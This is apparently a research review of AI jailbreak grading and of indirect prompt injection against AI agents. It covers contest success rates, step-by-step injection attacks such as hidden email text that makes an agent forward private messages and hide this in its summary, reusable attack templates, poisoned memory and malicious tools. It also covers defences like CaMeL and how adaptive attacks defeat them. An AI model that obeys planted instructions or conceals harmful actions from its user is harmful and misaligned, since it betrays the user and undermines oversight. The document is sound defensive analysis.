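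In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own system for grading jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that it scores capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match the first three scores in Anthropic's draft. The Forum's scale is more likely to become common practice than the one Anthropic published after its own model was withdrawn, because OpenAI is also a member, but AI developers would still be writing the rules for judging their own products.

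### Where to report a jailbreak

It is unclear when Amazon first told Anthropic about the bypass, or why it tested Fable 5. But the finding reached the White House by telephone within three days of the launch, which suggests that the normal channels were not working well.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how poor those channels are. Anthropic and OpenAI pay selected researchers to report jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but make them sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. A researcher who finds that one technique works on several companies' models may not be free to warn all of them. Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced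 step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

Companies have some reason to want secrecy, because a criminal can use a published jailbreak until the developer fixes it. Security researchers usually give a company a few months to fix a flaw before publishing it. A permanent ban on publication protects the company's reputation long after the danger has passed, and some researchers respond by posting their jailbreaks on social media straight away.

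After the withdrawal, Anthropic opened a better channel for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks that help with hacking. Anyone can submit one without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions, and the channel doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure explains the difference between the hacking and biology programmes better than the level of danger, since a biology jailbreak could do at least as much harm as a hacking one.

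Frontier Model Forum members also exchange jailbreaks privately, according to its *Progress Update*. This helps them fix shared weaknesses, but outsiders can't tell how often members exchange jailbreaks or how quickly they fix the weaknesses.

### Who should set the baseline

Capability gain depends on a baseline, meaning the tools an attacker is assumed to have already, so whoever chooses the baseline can often decide whether a jailbreak counts as serious. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called this choice an open question before the Fable 5 dispute.

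A developer has an incentive to choose a generous baseline, because finding that other models can do the same thing helps it avoid an embarrassing score and perhaps a recall. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in describing Mythos as better than every other model. Both claims can be true, as they may have been in June, but customers and governments shouldn't have to rely on the company's word for which abilities a jailbreak reached. The rule against lowering a level gives little protection here, because a developer benefits most from being lenient when it sets the first score.

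Honest assessors could disagree too, for at least three reasons:

- **Guarded models.** Suppose two closed models can each find a certain flaw, but only when jailbroken. If each counts as an existing tool for judging the other, both jailbreaks score zero and neither company has a reason to fix its own. A closed rival should count only for what it does with its safeguards working. An open-weight model can count for everything it can do, because attackers can remove its refusals.

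- **Reliability.** As Kimi K3's single success in ten runs on the simulated network showed, a model that can do a task may not do it reliably. The comparison should therefore give success rates and costs.

- **Time.** Because open models catch up, each score needs a date, and a low score today doesn't excuse a slow response when the jailbreak was still dangerous.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let developers keep grading jailbreaks for now, under published rules and with appeals to an independent expert. A company's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often this happened. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them and warn every affected developer at once. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI,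 a tool that sends reports about AI models to the same system, though companies don't have to take part.

The newsletter Resilient Cyber prefers an existing standards body such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks. OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI flaws, and the newsletter's author is a founding member of that project. A standards body could write fair rules for choosing a baseline, but someone would still have to run the models.

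CNAS would give that work to CAISI and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models across the industry, and judge how dangerous it was. CAISI is well suited to this because it already tests Chinese open-weight models and American closed ones on the same tasks. The government has also moved towards regular testing. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities.

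But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order against Anthropic, and the government was in a separate legal fight with the company over the use of its models in autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected. Kahn reports that an unnamed source told Axios the choice of Moussouris as reviewer had annoyed the White House because officials distrusted Moussouris's politics. A government assessor may overstate a jailbreak's severity for political reasons, just as a developer may understate it for commercial ones.

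CAISI could still run the comparison, provided it had to publish the result before the government restricted a model, or soon afterwards in an emergency. It could report the models it tried, the number of attempts and the success rates without revealing the jailbreak. Independent researchers could then repeat the tests on open-weight models. In the Fable 5 case, anyone with enough computing power could have checked whether Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws.

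## How often planted instructions take over an agent

The main question in the Fable 5 dispute was whether attackers could get the same help from another model. That question hardly matters for prompt injection, because the attacker wants something that belongs to the agent's user, such as private messages, money or source code.

### From planted text to harmful action

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, gives a simple example. Step by step, the attack works like this:

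1. An attacker sends an email with hidden text that says to forward the last month of internal messages to a certain address.
2. The user asks an agent to summarise the inbox. The agent's software gives the model the user's request and the text of the emails as one long input.
3. The model should treat the emails only as material to summarise. But the request and the emails are both just text, and the model has to rely largely on its training to tell which text to obey. If it gets this wrong, it uses its email tool to send the messages to the attacker.
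4. The agent writes the summary. If the summary doesn't mention the forwarded messages, the user has no reason to suspect anything.

The attack needs content that a stranger can influence, access to something valuable, and a way to act or send data out. If an agent reads the web but has no accounts or private files, a planted instruction can make it give a wrong answer but not steal anything. If an agent can open the user's mailbox but can't send, delete or change anything, the messages stay in the mailbox.

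Planted instructions can cause harm without making the agent send data anywhere. In one test scenario, hidden text in a marketing email told the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which would have caused the user to miss the deadline.

The attacker can also send the same email to a thousand people and wait for some of them to ask an agent for a summary.

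A downloaded model without safeguards is no substitute for the victim's agent, because it has no access to the victim's mailbox.

### The March 2026 competition

The public contest behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* gives the most detailed picture of how often planted instructions take over an agent. Gray Swan ran it with several AI companies and the British and American government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

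Of the 41 scenarios, 18 had the agent use tools for jobs such as shopping, finance or healthcare, 15 had it work on code, and 8 had it operate a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Software checked the action, and an AI judge scored the reply.

Contestants succeeded 8,648 times, a success rate of about 3.2%. It ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success rate was 4.8% against agents with tools, 3.1% against those operating a computer and 2.5% against those writing code. Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37.

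These rates count only attacks that the agent also concealed, so they are lower than the share of attempts that caused harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those. Opus 4.5 concealed about a quarter of its harmful actions, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its published rate. A user who notices an attack can sometimes undo the damage, but can't recall a message the agent has already sent.

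Other rules made the contest easier than a real attack. Contestants could read the conversation up to the point where their text appeared, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would have to guess how the victim's agent was set up. The paper therefore treats its rates as an upper bound for attacks that get one turn, and they don't show how often criminals succeed. (An attacker who could plant several messages and watch how the agent responded might do better.)

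The average rate was not much lower than in an earlier Gray Swan contest, for which Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reported a violation in about 4% of conversations. The comparison is loose because the contests used different models and rules.

Gray Swan then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked on each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a downloadable model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker therefore gains little by practising in private on a weak open model if the victim uses a strong closed one. They have to practise on the strong model itself, where the developer may notice.

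### The same model at 0.1% and at 57%

Gray Swan uses attacks from its contests in a fixed test for newer models. Anthropic reports that a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1, and that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, the success rate was 4.8% against Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another company. The rates for most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

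These figures depend heavily on the test. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's July results, in which Opus 5 scored 2.0% with 15 attempts. By September, the reported test had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the same model's score had more than doubled.

Two tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. In Gray Swan's July results, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's own average rates as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

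The attacker's preparation matters even more than the choice of scenarios. Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 against Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Shade practised on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models and then had 200 attempts at each. The table shows results without Anthropic's special protections against injection.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attacker | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
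|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer | Shade | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Using a browser | Fixed attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Writing code | Shade | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Writing code | A stronger version of Shade | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |

Anthropic regards the last row as a stress test, since real attackers can't usually practise on the exact task their victim will set. Its injection safeguards cut the 57% to 13%, though at least one attack still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

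All the successful attacks in that last test came while an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, was answering. Fable 5.1, like Fable 5, passes requests to Opus 4.8 when its hacking classifier flags them, and it did so for about 64% of the requests in this test. No attack worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A safeguard meant to stop users from misusing the model may therefore have made honest users' agents easier to hijack. The classifier may also have passed the most aggressive attacks to Opus 4.8 and left Fable 5.1 with the easier ones. The two models did equally well on Gray Swan's fixed test.

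Tests by other companies give very different results. Cohen and Segal (2026) report in *ENT-IPI Bench* that eight leading models each failed in most of the 147 workplace scenarios. Their company, Alice, sells AI security, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results, just as Anthropic has an interest in reassuring ones.

In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the best of the 24 models, and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the worst. Gray Swan's contests collect jailbreaks as well as injections, so these are not rates for injection alone.

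### What a small rate means over many attempts

The formula that Greenblatt and Shlegeris used for catching a persistent misuser also applies to planted instructions. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

Repetition helped the defender in their example, but here it helps the attacker.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
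|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The most robust model in the March contest had an attack success rate of 0.5%. At that rate, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Even 1,000 attempts by email cost almost nothing.

In tests that repeat the attack, attackers succeed less often than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for 10 and 100 attempts on an older Gray Swan test with particularly strong attacks. VentureBeat reports figures for 200 attempts from an Anthropic system card of February 2026, and Schneier's post gives the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.

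| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Test found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude model, February 2026 | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the chance that repeated attempts will succeed because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so an attack that has failed fifty times in one setting will probably fail the next time too. Repeated attempts also give the user or the developer more chances to notice the attack.

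The formula can also underestimate the danger, because attackers can set up the same agent on their own account, try different wordings until one works, and send only that one to victims. When Gray Swan repeated successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half worked again. If the victim's setup closely resembles the attacker's, the chance that the attack works on the victim may be nearer 50% than 0.5%. At a 0.5% success rate, the attacker needs about 200 practice attempts on average to find a wording that works.

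A working attack may also be reusable. In the March contest, one template that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Users' risks are also linked, because many people use the same agent. Suppose an attacker sends one email to 1,000 users and the average success rate is 0.5%. If each user's risk is independent, about five lose their data. At the other extreme, one email in 200 works on all 1,000 users and the rest fail. The average is still five victims per email, but a developer that tests its agent against a sample of attacks could easily miss the rare email that works on everyone.

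### Attacks outside the laboratory

Security companies report that planted instructions are becoming common. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that Check Point's detections rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all the prompts the company observed. A detection doesn't mean that anything was stolen, and the count may include harmless pranks like the LinkedIn user's request for Old English.

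Much of the public evidence consists of researchers' demonstrations. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes an attack that gave xAI's Grok encrypted instructions. Grok decrypted them in the isolated environment where it runs code, then leaked the user's full chat history without the user clicking anything. Encryption would probably hide such instructions from a filter that reads only the incoming text.

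An attack can also take effect long after the agent reads the text. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports a warning from the security company Forcepoint about agents that keep notes between tasks. Such an agent can store a false statement from a web page as a fact and rely on it weeks later in unrelated work. By then the user may not know where the statement came from.

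Criminals have begun to try this themselves. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that researchers at Zscaler, another security company, found live websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. We can't tell from the websites whether any agent paid. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are also developing tools for such attacks.

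Confirmed losses are much rarer in the public record. The clearest case is the theft, described earlier, of an AI vendor's API keys through instructions planted in its testing system. The small number of known cases is somewhat reassuring, but victims may not know what happened to them. An attack that meets the contest's standard for concealment leaves nothing suspicious in the agent's reply, and few people read an agent's full log.

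Planted instructions can also come from a company the user trusts. In December 2026 a developer in China was using an AI agent with Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool when ordinary queries began to return errors. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that some of these errors contained a long block of English addressed to the agent, with requests for the user's login name, email address and public IP address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task and instructions.

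Alibaba Cloud said it was trying to separate automated abuse from normal use, and that a high rate of requests had triggered the message. The request rate doesn't fully explain the message, because the developer could later get the same one with a single request. The company has promised to stop sending such prompts. The developer sent no data, and there is no evidence that any other agent did.

This was a fairly mild attempt, since it asked for identifying details rather than passwords or money. But it came from the provider's real servers with a valid security certificate, so an agent that trusted content because it came from a known company would have had no defence against it.

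### Other ways to reach the same user

Someone who wants a particular user's data can also steal a password, exploit an agent that has more access than it needs, or get the user to install malicious software.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Would a more robust model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | The agent reads the text and obeys it | Yes |
| Malicious tool for the agent | The user connects the tool, and the agent obeys its description | Yes |
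| Malicious browser extension | The user installs it | Little or not at all |
| Stolen password or key | A leak, a theft or a phishing email | No |
| Excessive permissions | Control of the agent by some other means | No, except by making that control harder to get |

Invariant Labs, a security company, demonstrated the malicious tool in April 2025. According to SmarterArticles, the tool was first described as a source of random daily facts, but it later changed its description to instruct the agent to send the user's WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number. The user never had to approve the malicious tool's actions, because the agent sent the messages through the real WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved. This form of prompt injection works only on people who connect the malicious tool.

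A browser extension can do similar damage without fooling the model. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research on Claude for Chrome, an agent that works inside the browser. A click could start any of nine built-in tasks, and the agent didn't check that the click came from the user. Six lines of code in another extension could fake the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Even a model that never obeyed planted text would have carried out the task, because the request appeared to come from its user.

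A stolen password is even simpler, because someone who can log in to the mailbox can read the messages without an agent. But injection still has one advantage for the attacker, since the victim doesn't have to install anything or give anything away and only has to ask their agent to do its ordinary work.

We have too few figures to rank these routes by money lost. Among the cases with figures, stolen credentials did more damage, since the hacktivist with the stolen API keys broke into at least 14 organisations. The comparison is rough because that attacker wanted an AI model to use, rather than an agent user's data. The tool and extension attacks were demonstrations with no known victims.

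Attackers can also combine the routes. The one clear loss from planted instructions was a theft of API keys, which the group could then use like any other stolen credentials.

Permissions can make an agent's mistake much more harmful, however the attacker gets in. The company that found the flaw in Claude for Chrome rated it high severity by default, but critical if the user had turned on the "Act without asking" setting. With that setting on, Claude would read the user's private data without any visible sign.

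## Whether agents need robust models or restricted systems

An agent that acts without asking its user depends on the model to tell a planted instruction from a real one. Some researchers and developers think training can make models good enough at this. Others expect that some attack will always get through, and want the software around the model to limit what the model can do when one does. Most companies do some of both, so they mainly disagree about which to rely on when an agent handles something valuable.

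### Training models to ignore planted instructions

Developers combine several methods:

- They rank the sources of instructions. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to put what the developer and user ask for above anything it reads in outside content.
- They train on attacks, hiding instructions in emails and web pages and rewarding the model for carrying on with the user's task.
- They mark outside text with special symbols, or repeat the user's request after it.
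- They add detectors, which are classifiers that block incoming text if it looks like an injection.

A model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing, but an agent has to ignore one sentence in an email and still use the rest. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe a training reward that requires both:

**reward = task completed × (1 − planted instruction obeyed)**

Each term is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An agent that gives up whenever an email looks odd scores 0, just like one that obeys the attacker.

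Anthropic's models have quickly become harder to attack. In Anthropic's browser tests, which gave an attacker 100 attempts per scenario, 13.8% of attacks worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% on Claude Opus 4.5. Extra safeguards cut those rates to 1.9% and 1.4%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that by July 2026 no attack worked on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Progress elsewhere has been slower. In the July figures Schneier quotes, GPT-5.6 Sol was barely harder to attack than its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

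Zero failures in 129 scenarios would be compatible with a failure rate of about 2%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of what agents encounter. In Anthropic's browser tests two months later, some fixed attacks worked on Claude Fable 5.1 when it had no extra protections. OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", thinks users should plan for failures. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he warns against giving one agent private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out, because data theft requires all three.

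The channels through which an agent can leak data are easy to overlook. If an agent can load an image from a web address, an attacker can get it to put stolen data in that address. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such leaks between 2023 and 2025. The companies fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel rather than by making the model harder to fool.

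Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. It widens the third item to include any action that changes something, such as deleting a file or making a payment. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of the three within a session. If it needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must supervise it. For an agent that manages email, the developer has three options:

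- The agent reads only messages from trusted senders.
- It reads everything but has no access to real private data.
- It reads everything, including private messages, but can write only to trusted people unless the user approves the draft.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar position. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form that expects a name. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model doesn't separate them, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted assistant that outsiders can always trick into using its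 powers for them.

On this view, an agent reading a stranger's email should have no more power than the developer would give that stranger. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, it may need to do the job without a language model.

This argument shows that nothing in a model's design guarantees the separation, but it doesn't show how often a well-trained model will fail. Occasional failures may be tolerable in an agent that sorts newsletters. Willison replies that a defence that stops 99% of attacks is inadequate as security, because attackers look for the other 1%.

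### An email task in CaMeL

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the best-known attempt to build such limits into an agent. It uses two models and an ordinary program that runs their plan. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

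1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. The program fetches the email. CaMeL labels the text as untrusted, because a stranger could have written it.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. It can't call any tools, so if the email tells it to forward the whole inbox, it has no means of doing so.
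4. CaMeL stores the address without showing it to the planning model. The address came from an untrusted email, so CaMeL labels it untrusted too.
5. Before sending, CaMeL checks a rule that allows email only to trusted recipients. If the address is on the user's list, the reminder goes out. Otherwise CaMeL asks the user.

Suppose the email contains hidden text with a false address for Bob. The quarantined model may well return that address. Willison's earlier design, which had the two models but not the labels, would then have sent the message to the attacker. That hardly matters for a reminder, but it would if the user had asked the agent to send Bob a confidential document. In CaMeL, the false address fails the check in step 5, so the attacker succeeds only if the user approves it.

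The labels and rules don't ensure that the quarantined model's answers are accurate. Planted text can still make it leave an important deadline out of a summary. Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date.

### What CaMeL blocks and what it costs

Researchers have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks, 97 of which include no attack. He et al. used two small models. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing design, adapted CaMeL's published code for a separate run.

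| Test | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 33.3% | 1.7% | 62% | 58% |
| He and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5% | 1.3% | 40% | 41% |
| *SecureClaw* | Not given | 0% | Not given | 30% |

CaMeL stops nearly all of these attacks in each of the tests, but the measured loss of usefulness varies. *SecureClaw*'s own system completed 59 of the 97 harmless tasks, while CaMeL completed 29. Differences in how testers set up CaMeL may explain part of the variation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that the planning model has to write its program before it sees any results, so it needs to know in advance what each tool's output will look like. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't include this information, and the researchers had to add it to get reasonable performance.

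Attacks also make CaMeL less useful even when they fail. On Qwen3-4B, CaMeL completed 37% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 44% for the unprotected agent.

CaMeL's rules account for much of its protection and much of the drop in the number of tasks it completes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its rules switched off, and 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. Separating the two models is therefore not enough to stop an attacker who only needs to change an address or an amount.

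### Published defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed each attack to suit the defence. In one method, a language model proposed many versions of an attack, software scored them, and the model rewrote the best ones. Ten of the defences were meant wholly or partly for prompt injection, including these:

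| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's instructions | 96% |
| PromptGuard, Protect AI, Model Armor | Detect suspicious text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | 71% |
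| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for repeated actions | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

Against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, spotlighting and sandwiching had kept the success rate as low as 1%, and Meta-SecAlign had reported 2%.

Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office instructions. In one, the attacker told the agent that company policy required it to record every rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain file. A detector strict enough to block that message would also block a lot of ordinary email. Another attack presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to finish before it could do what the user wanted, so repeating the user's request made no difference.

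Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 people. Together, the contestants broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69% of them.

The tests measured whether a determined attacker could break each defence, not what resources that would take. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and those trying to get past detectors could see each detector's confidence score, which a criminal attacking someone else's agent usually can't. A defence that fails after hundreds of attempts can still stop a careless attacker or give the developer time to notice. But the results are good evidence that a low success rate for fixed attacks is a poor guide to how well a defence will withstand a skilled attacker.

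None of the 12 defences in the study restricted the agent the way CaMeL does. The results therefore weaken the case for relying on training and detectors, but they do not show that restrictions would have withstood the attacks.

### When a larger set of attacks trains a weaker agent

Developers could respond by training on more attacks, but in November 2026, He and colleagues found that this can backfire. They ran two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

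The researchers then trained agents on each collection, either by imitation of good behaviour or by reinforcement learning, and tested them on 40 new tasks with three unfamiliar kinds of attack. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack worked best. The last column shows agents trained on a third collection, which came from the researchers' own attacker.

| Agent and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
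|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |

The agents trained on PISmith's larger collection did worse in three of the four cases. He and colleagues think PISmith found a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished, and reused them with different wording, which would teach agents to resist those tricks and little else.

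The evidence for this is weaker than the headline suggests. Only the first row shows a large gap, 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The other gaps are one or two tasks, and PISmith's collection for Llama was only slightly larger than RL-Hammer's. The test was also deliberately hard. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that simple attacks had already broken all 40 tasks on an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The table compares trained agents with each other, so it doesn't show that training is worse than no training.

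The last column supports the explanation better. PIPETTE's collections were the largest of all, but its attacker earned an extra reward for variety:

**variety reward = attack succeeded × (1 − share explained by known tricks)**

A language model judges how fully known tricks explain each new attack. An attack that only changes a few words of an earlier one gets almost no credit, while one that fools the agent in a new way gets a lot. More attacks seem to help as long as they use different methods.

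The full PIPETTE system also trains the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request. Attackers who rewrote their messages over about 250 attempts then succeeded on 0% to 10% of the tasks, depending on the model. The stronger attack's success rate against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which was already trained to rank instruction sources, fell from 92.5% to 10%. The trained agents completed about as many harmless tasks as before. A simpler method, training by imitation on RL-Hammer's attacks, had cut Llama's completion rate from 40% to 15%.

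These low rates may rise against a better attacker. Meta-SecAlign failed 12.5% of the time under He and colleagues' strongest search and 96% of the time under Nasr and colleagues'. The models and tasks differed, but He and colleagues' attacker was also a small model, with 4 billion parameters and no instructions written specifically to beat PIPETTE. Nobody has yet reported a contest in which skilled people attack PIPETTE.

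### Tasks in which outside text has to steer

Restrictions work best when the user has already said exactly what to do. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts tasks by how much the user lets outside content decide, and finds that defences do worse as outside content decides more. The examples in the table below are from the paper, and the last column applies CaMeL's design to them.

| What the user leaves open | Example | What a plan fixed in advance can do |
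|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Change my address to the one I give here | Complete the task without consulting outside text |
| The details | Pay the bill in this file | Fix the action, then check the payee or ask the user |
| The action itself | Do everything on the to-do list at this web address | Very little, because the plan depends on the list |

A system could let the planning model write a program that reads the list and follows any instructions in it. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL's planner wrote such a program when a user asked it to follow the instructions in a file. With the rules off, an attacker who controlled the file could direct the agent as if the two models were not separated.

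Standard tests hide this weakness. *AgentDyn* (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, so a defence can score well by sticking to the original one. Real websites also contain instructions that the agent should follow, such as a request to log in before paying, and *AgentDyn*'s own tasks include such instructions. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes *AgentDyn*'s tasks as averaging about seven steps, with at least one outside instruction that the agent must follow to finish, so a system that discards every outside instruction will fail them all.

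The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through screenshots, because they need to see the screen to know where to click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out in advance what to do in every situation it could foresee. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with four for an AgentDojo task. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without restrictions, the restricted agent completed 31 on its first attempt and 62 at least once in five attempts.

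An attacker can still choose which branch of an approved plan the agent follows. Many plans include a step for closing a cookie notice, so Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice inside an advertisement. The model reading the screen mistook it for a real one, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. The plan allowed that click, so it did not prevent the attack.

Newer designs recover much of the lost usefulness. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes a system that gives the planning model only the parts of the screen that strangers can't write. If the agent needs a value from elsewhere, a component without access to that value predicts what it should be, and ordinary software checks for a match. For example, an agent looking for a Python package that prints coloured text can use the name "termcolor" from a forum post if the planning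 model can supply the same name without access to the post. The system completed 86.2% of one set of tasks, compared with 18.5% for Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL, and no attack succeeded.

This requires a trusted source to check against, which an agent won't have for a package released yesterday. Users must also list the websites and contacts they trust, and the agent works only on those sites. That suits a company's accounts department better than someone who wants an agent to search the open web. Seip and colleagues also assume that trusted sites stay trustworthy, so their system might not have caught the instructions that Alibaba Cloud's own servers sent to agents.

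Coding agents have a similar difficulty. To fix a program, an agent may need to read a stranger's bug report, follow the installation guide for an unfamiliar package and respond to error messages. Meta suggests that a coding agent with access to a company's live systems should read only material from approved authors. This is practical for internal code, but most software relies on packages written by outsiders. Anthropic's stress test also showed that models resist attacks poorly on coding tasks.

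Developers can sometimes split the work between an agent and a person. The agent could read public documentation and write code on an isolated machine with no passwords or customer data, and the person could review the code before it reaches the live system. A deceived agent could still write bad code, but it couldn't directly steal passwords or customer data. The review takes time, though, and reviewers can miss a well-hidden flaw.

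### Users who approve everything

CaMeL and the Rule of Two both fall back on asking the user for approval. Someone who has approved fifty harmless requests in a morning may not read the next one. Willison points out that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while tired from jet lag. Approval doesn't help when an agent works overnight. Some users also turn it off, as people can in Claude for Chrome with the "Act without asking" setting that Constantin describes.

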